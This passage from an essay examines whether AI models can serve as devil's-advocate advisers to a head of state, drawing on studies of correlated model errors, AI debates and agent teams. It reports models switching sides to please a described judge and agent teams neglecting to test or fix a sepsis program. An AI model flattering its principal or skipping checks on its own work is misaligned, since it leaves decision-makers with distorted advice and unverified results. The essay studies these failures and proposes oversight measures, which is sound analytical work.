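Two copies of one AI model have this problem in a stronger form. They have the same training and differ only in their instructions and in the randomness in how a model chooses its words. If the model suggests waiting in one answer out of ten, both copies will leave it out 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If it never suggests waiting, adding more copies will not help. If the model assumes that the neighbour is bluffing, both advocates will build their cases on that assumption. The president can order one of them to deny it, but only after somebody has noticed it.

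That argument is inferred from how the models work, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gives it some support. The paper scored how similar in meaning answers to the same question were, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for answers from different people.

Such scores can exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier study that counted answers as converging if they scored above 0.8. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold. It also found that changing the instructions reliably made a model's answers more varied, so a president should at least tell each copy to look for options the other might miss.

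Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many of them probably learned from the same collections of web pages. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

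The overlap was greater still on questions about Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. This is a good reason for a president to hear the minority's argument instead of counting votes, although the president must then recognise which minority is right.

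Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent advice a panel of models gives. Nine models from seven families of related models judged whether one statement followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), where 8 is the number of other judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had given, which may make the human panels look better than they were.

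Forecasting is closer to what a president's advisers do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from separate research.

Sometimes no available model has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). This was more than twice the rate predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. Chen still found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

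How much a second model helps depends on the models' accuracy as well as their similarity. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept p² + r × p(1 − p) of them. In tests that read the models' internal signals, r averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families.

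Suppose each of two advisers accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, as for two advisers from one family, both would accept 4.2%. With different makers, the correlation would be 0.26 and both would accept 3.3%. Halving each adviser's error rate to 5%, while staying with one family, would reduce the share to 2.0%. A president would therefore gain more from halving both advisers' error rates than from choosing advisers with different makers.

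In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), by contrast, different models playing computer security experts rarely gave similar answers. But each model's answers also varied between runs, and the models agreed little with real experts. Much of their disagreement may have been noise, which would not give a president a useful second opinion.

In the test most relevant to executives, researchers asked seven models to choose between two business strategies, such as long-term and short-term growth (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The models usually favored the same fashionable choice. For instance, they strongly preferred distinctive products to low prices, although some very successful companies compete on price. A chief executive who consulted all seven might never hear a good case for low prices.

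AI advisers therefore share this failure, and it is probably worse among copies of one model than among a group of officials. A human advocate with separate sources, like the retired ambassador, is still better at finding a missing option.

### Equal skill with unequal cases

George wanted advocates with comparable resources, which is hard to arrange when one ministry has forty analysts and another has three. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled, and adding the second costs almost nothing. They also have equal information if both receive the same evidence, such as the defence ministry's photographs.

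This advantage disappears when the president uses different models to get more independent advice. In the 2025 debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, even though each model argued both sides. A custodian could handle this by running every debate twice, swapping the models' sides the second time. If the president prefers soldiers only when the stronger model argues for them, that model's skill probably explains the preference.

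Speaking order also affects the judge's decision. In some of the debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round, and the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. Having both sides submit each round's argument at the same time removes that advantage.

Arguing two cases with equal skill does not make them equally good. It is often hard to find a capable official to defend a bad plan, and that difficulty is a clue for the president. An AI system will write a fluent defence of almost anything, so the president loses that clue. GPT-5's preference for arguments against the writer's own belief is another warning that polish is a poor guide to which case is better. Human judges of AI debates pick the true side more often than the false one, so skill does not hide the difference completely, but it may hide enough of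 it to matter.

One remedy is to ask each model for its own estimate before anyone assigns the sides. The custodian could ask several times, in new conversations and with different wording, as Carro and colleagues did when they measured models' beliefs. If both advocates had put the chance of a bluff at 20%, the president should know this before hearing one of them argue that the neighbour is bluffing. The models' estimates could still be wrong in the same way, and nobody has tested whether showing them to decision-makers improves decisions.

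### Can an AI adviser be domesticated?

The doubters Thomson described softened their objections because they wanted to stay in the group and keep their influence for the next argument. An AI adviser has no career to protect and can keep raising the same objection without losing a promotion, so this human cause of domestication is absent.

But AI systems often defer to the person they are addressing, which researchers call sycophancy. In part of the 2025 experiment, each model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's own belief. For example, a model that usually put duty above revenge was told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. All four models frequently switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when given no description of the judge.

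The researchers had told the models to convince the judge, so switching may have been good tactics rather than flattery. Either way, an adviser that chooses whichever side the president already favours is useless as a challenger. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may defer more or less. Rogelberg also mentions 2025 research in *Nature* on AI systems that confirm their users' biases instead of giving them data.

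Assigning sides should reduce the problem, because the debate instructions forbade the models to abandon their position. A lone AI adviser has more freedom to drift towards the president's view. Even with fixed sides, both advocates might avoid arguments they expect the president to dislike. This is an inference, because the experiment measured which side the models chose, not which arguments they left out.

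A more serious danger is that whoever writes the AI adviser's instructions can limit its objections. If the defence minister's staff write them, they might ask for "constructive" objections that accept the decision to send soldiers. Ball's colleagues took years to turn him into a dissenter they could live with, but a minister's staff could do the same to an AI adviser with one sentence that the president might never see.

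The order in which options are listed can affect an AI adviser's answer. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina reports that reversing the order of the two options made ChatGPT 19% less likely to give its usual answer on five of the seven business dilemmas. When she and her colleagues allowed it to avoid the choice, it often recommended doing both. Such an answer may suit everyone in the room, but it can hide a disagreement, much as a private bargain between departments can. The president's combination in the border case was different because it came out of an open argument.

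The instructions should therefore come from someone outside the ministry whose plan is under review, and the president and the other ministers should be able to read them.

### When checking is nobody's job

People in groups often fail to act because each assumes that someone else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have no embarrassment or fear of blame to hold them back, but they tend to stay within the task they were given.

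Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured the effect in five Anthropic models. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

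The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so more capable models are not always worse in teams.

Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. They explained much less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it in only one model.

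Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent "ethics lead" also helped.

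Like George's custodian, the safety lead is responsible for the whole instead of one part. The instructions also let it overrule the others' work, which gives it the leverage Destler thought a custodian would lack. But the lead pursues a particular goal and can change the product, while George wanted a custodian who favours no policy. The sepsis score rewarded only catching more cases, so a lead that treated too many patients would have scored well. The experiment supports making one adviser responsible for checking the whole plan, but it doesn't show that this adviser should be neutral.

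The agents were also colleagues building one product, not advocates for rival plans. Two AI advocates would plausibly leave the same gaps, but this is an inference. If the advocate for sending soldiers covers the military case and the advocate for sending monitors covers the diplomatic one, both may fail to ask whether the ally's ports can receive the ships.

### A custodian who cannot follow the argument

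If the two AI advocates disagree about a technical analysis that no official understands, a third AI system appointed as custodian may share the advocates' mistakes. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

An official can do much of a custodian's work without understanding every argument. They can make sure both sides have the same papers, the instructions are fair, and the models swap sides. They can also look for a human advocate for a missing option and send someone to check a fact on the ground.

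Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no expertise. The custodian asks each AI system, separately, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. In their example, the claims are that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A system that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two systems each accept both claims, the custodian knows that they share an error, even without knowing which claim is false.

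The check misses consistent errors, because a system that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is as consistent as a system that is right. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted in their written answers. It will probably catch fewer errors as models become more consistent, so it may help least with the best advisers.

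A custodian could also plant a known error in the papers for a practice debate and see whether the opposing advocate finds it. That would test the advocates without requiring the official to judge a new argument, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The best candidate is probably a human official outside the competing ministries, with the president's support and a few technical experts. If even the experts can't follow the argument, this official can certify that the debate was fair, but not that the winning argument was right. The president should then prefer a plan that is easy to reverse. This advice is a judgment about how to adapt George's system, not an experimental finding.

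### Objections without limit

Human critics have limited time, so they must choose which objections are worth making. An AI system can write forty objections to every plan, so the president can learn only from the content of the objections, as in the Bayes example.

Suppose one of the forty objections would expose a disastrous mistake, but the president's staff has time to investigate only five. If they choose at random, they have a 12.5% chance of finding it. A human critic who makes only five objections, but includes the important one half the time, is much more useful.

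Lee and colleagues had tried to prevent one form of this problem by having their AI critic discard objections that were too similar to its earlier ones, but not everyone stayed attentive. One junior participant thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

Unlimited objections could also make a token review look more convincing. A minister who has answered forty criticisms can claim to have tested the plan thoroughly, even if none of the answers could have changed it.

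Because AI critics are inexpensive, they can examine a plan at the start, before any minister has defended it in public, while human critics often arrive too late. To keep the benefit of this early review, the custodian could limit the system to three objections and require it to name the evidence that would settle each one. The system should also be allowed to report that it found nothing serious. Without limits like these, AI advisers will probably make criticism that is only a formality more common, though no study has measured this over months of real decisions.

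### The verdicts

| Failure | Human cause | Does an AI adviser have the cause? | Verdict | Finding or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing poorly for an assigned side | Lack of conviction | Possibly, since models have stable preferences | Unclear | Finding, but the judge may have shared the debaters' views |
| Listeners discount the critic | They know the critic is playing a role | Yes, if they know someone assigned its side | Probably shared by a lone critic, less by a pair | Mostly inference |
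| Everyone has the same blind spot | Shared briefings and conversations | Yes, through shared or overlapping training | Shared, probably worst with copies | Finding for factual errors, inference for options missing from policy debates |
| One side has more resources | Differences in staff, rank and skill | Not with two copies and the same papers | Largely avoided | Inference |
| A weak case looks strong | A skilful advocate | Yes, on every side | Probably worse | Mostly inference |
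| Dissenters become domesticated | Career and the wish to belong | No, but AI systems defer and officials can configure them | Shared, for different reasons | Finding for deference, inference for configuration |
| Nobody checks the whole plan | Each person leaves it to someone else | Yes, agents tend to stay within their tasks | Shared, but a named lead helps | Finding for teams of AI agents, inference for advocates |
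| Dissent becomes a ritual | Objections are familiar or come too late | Yes, objections are easy to produce and ignore | Probably worse without limits | Mostly inference |
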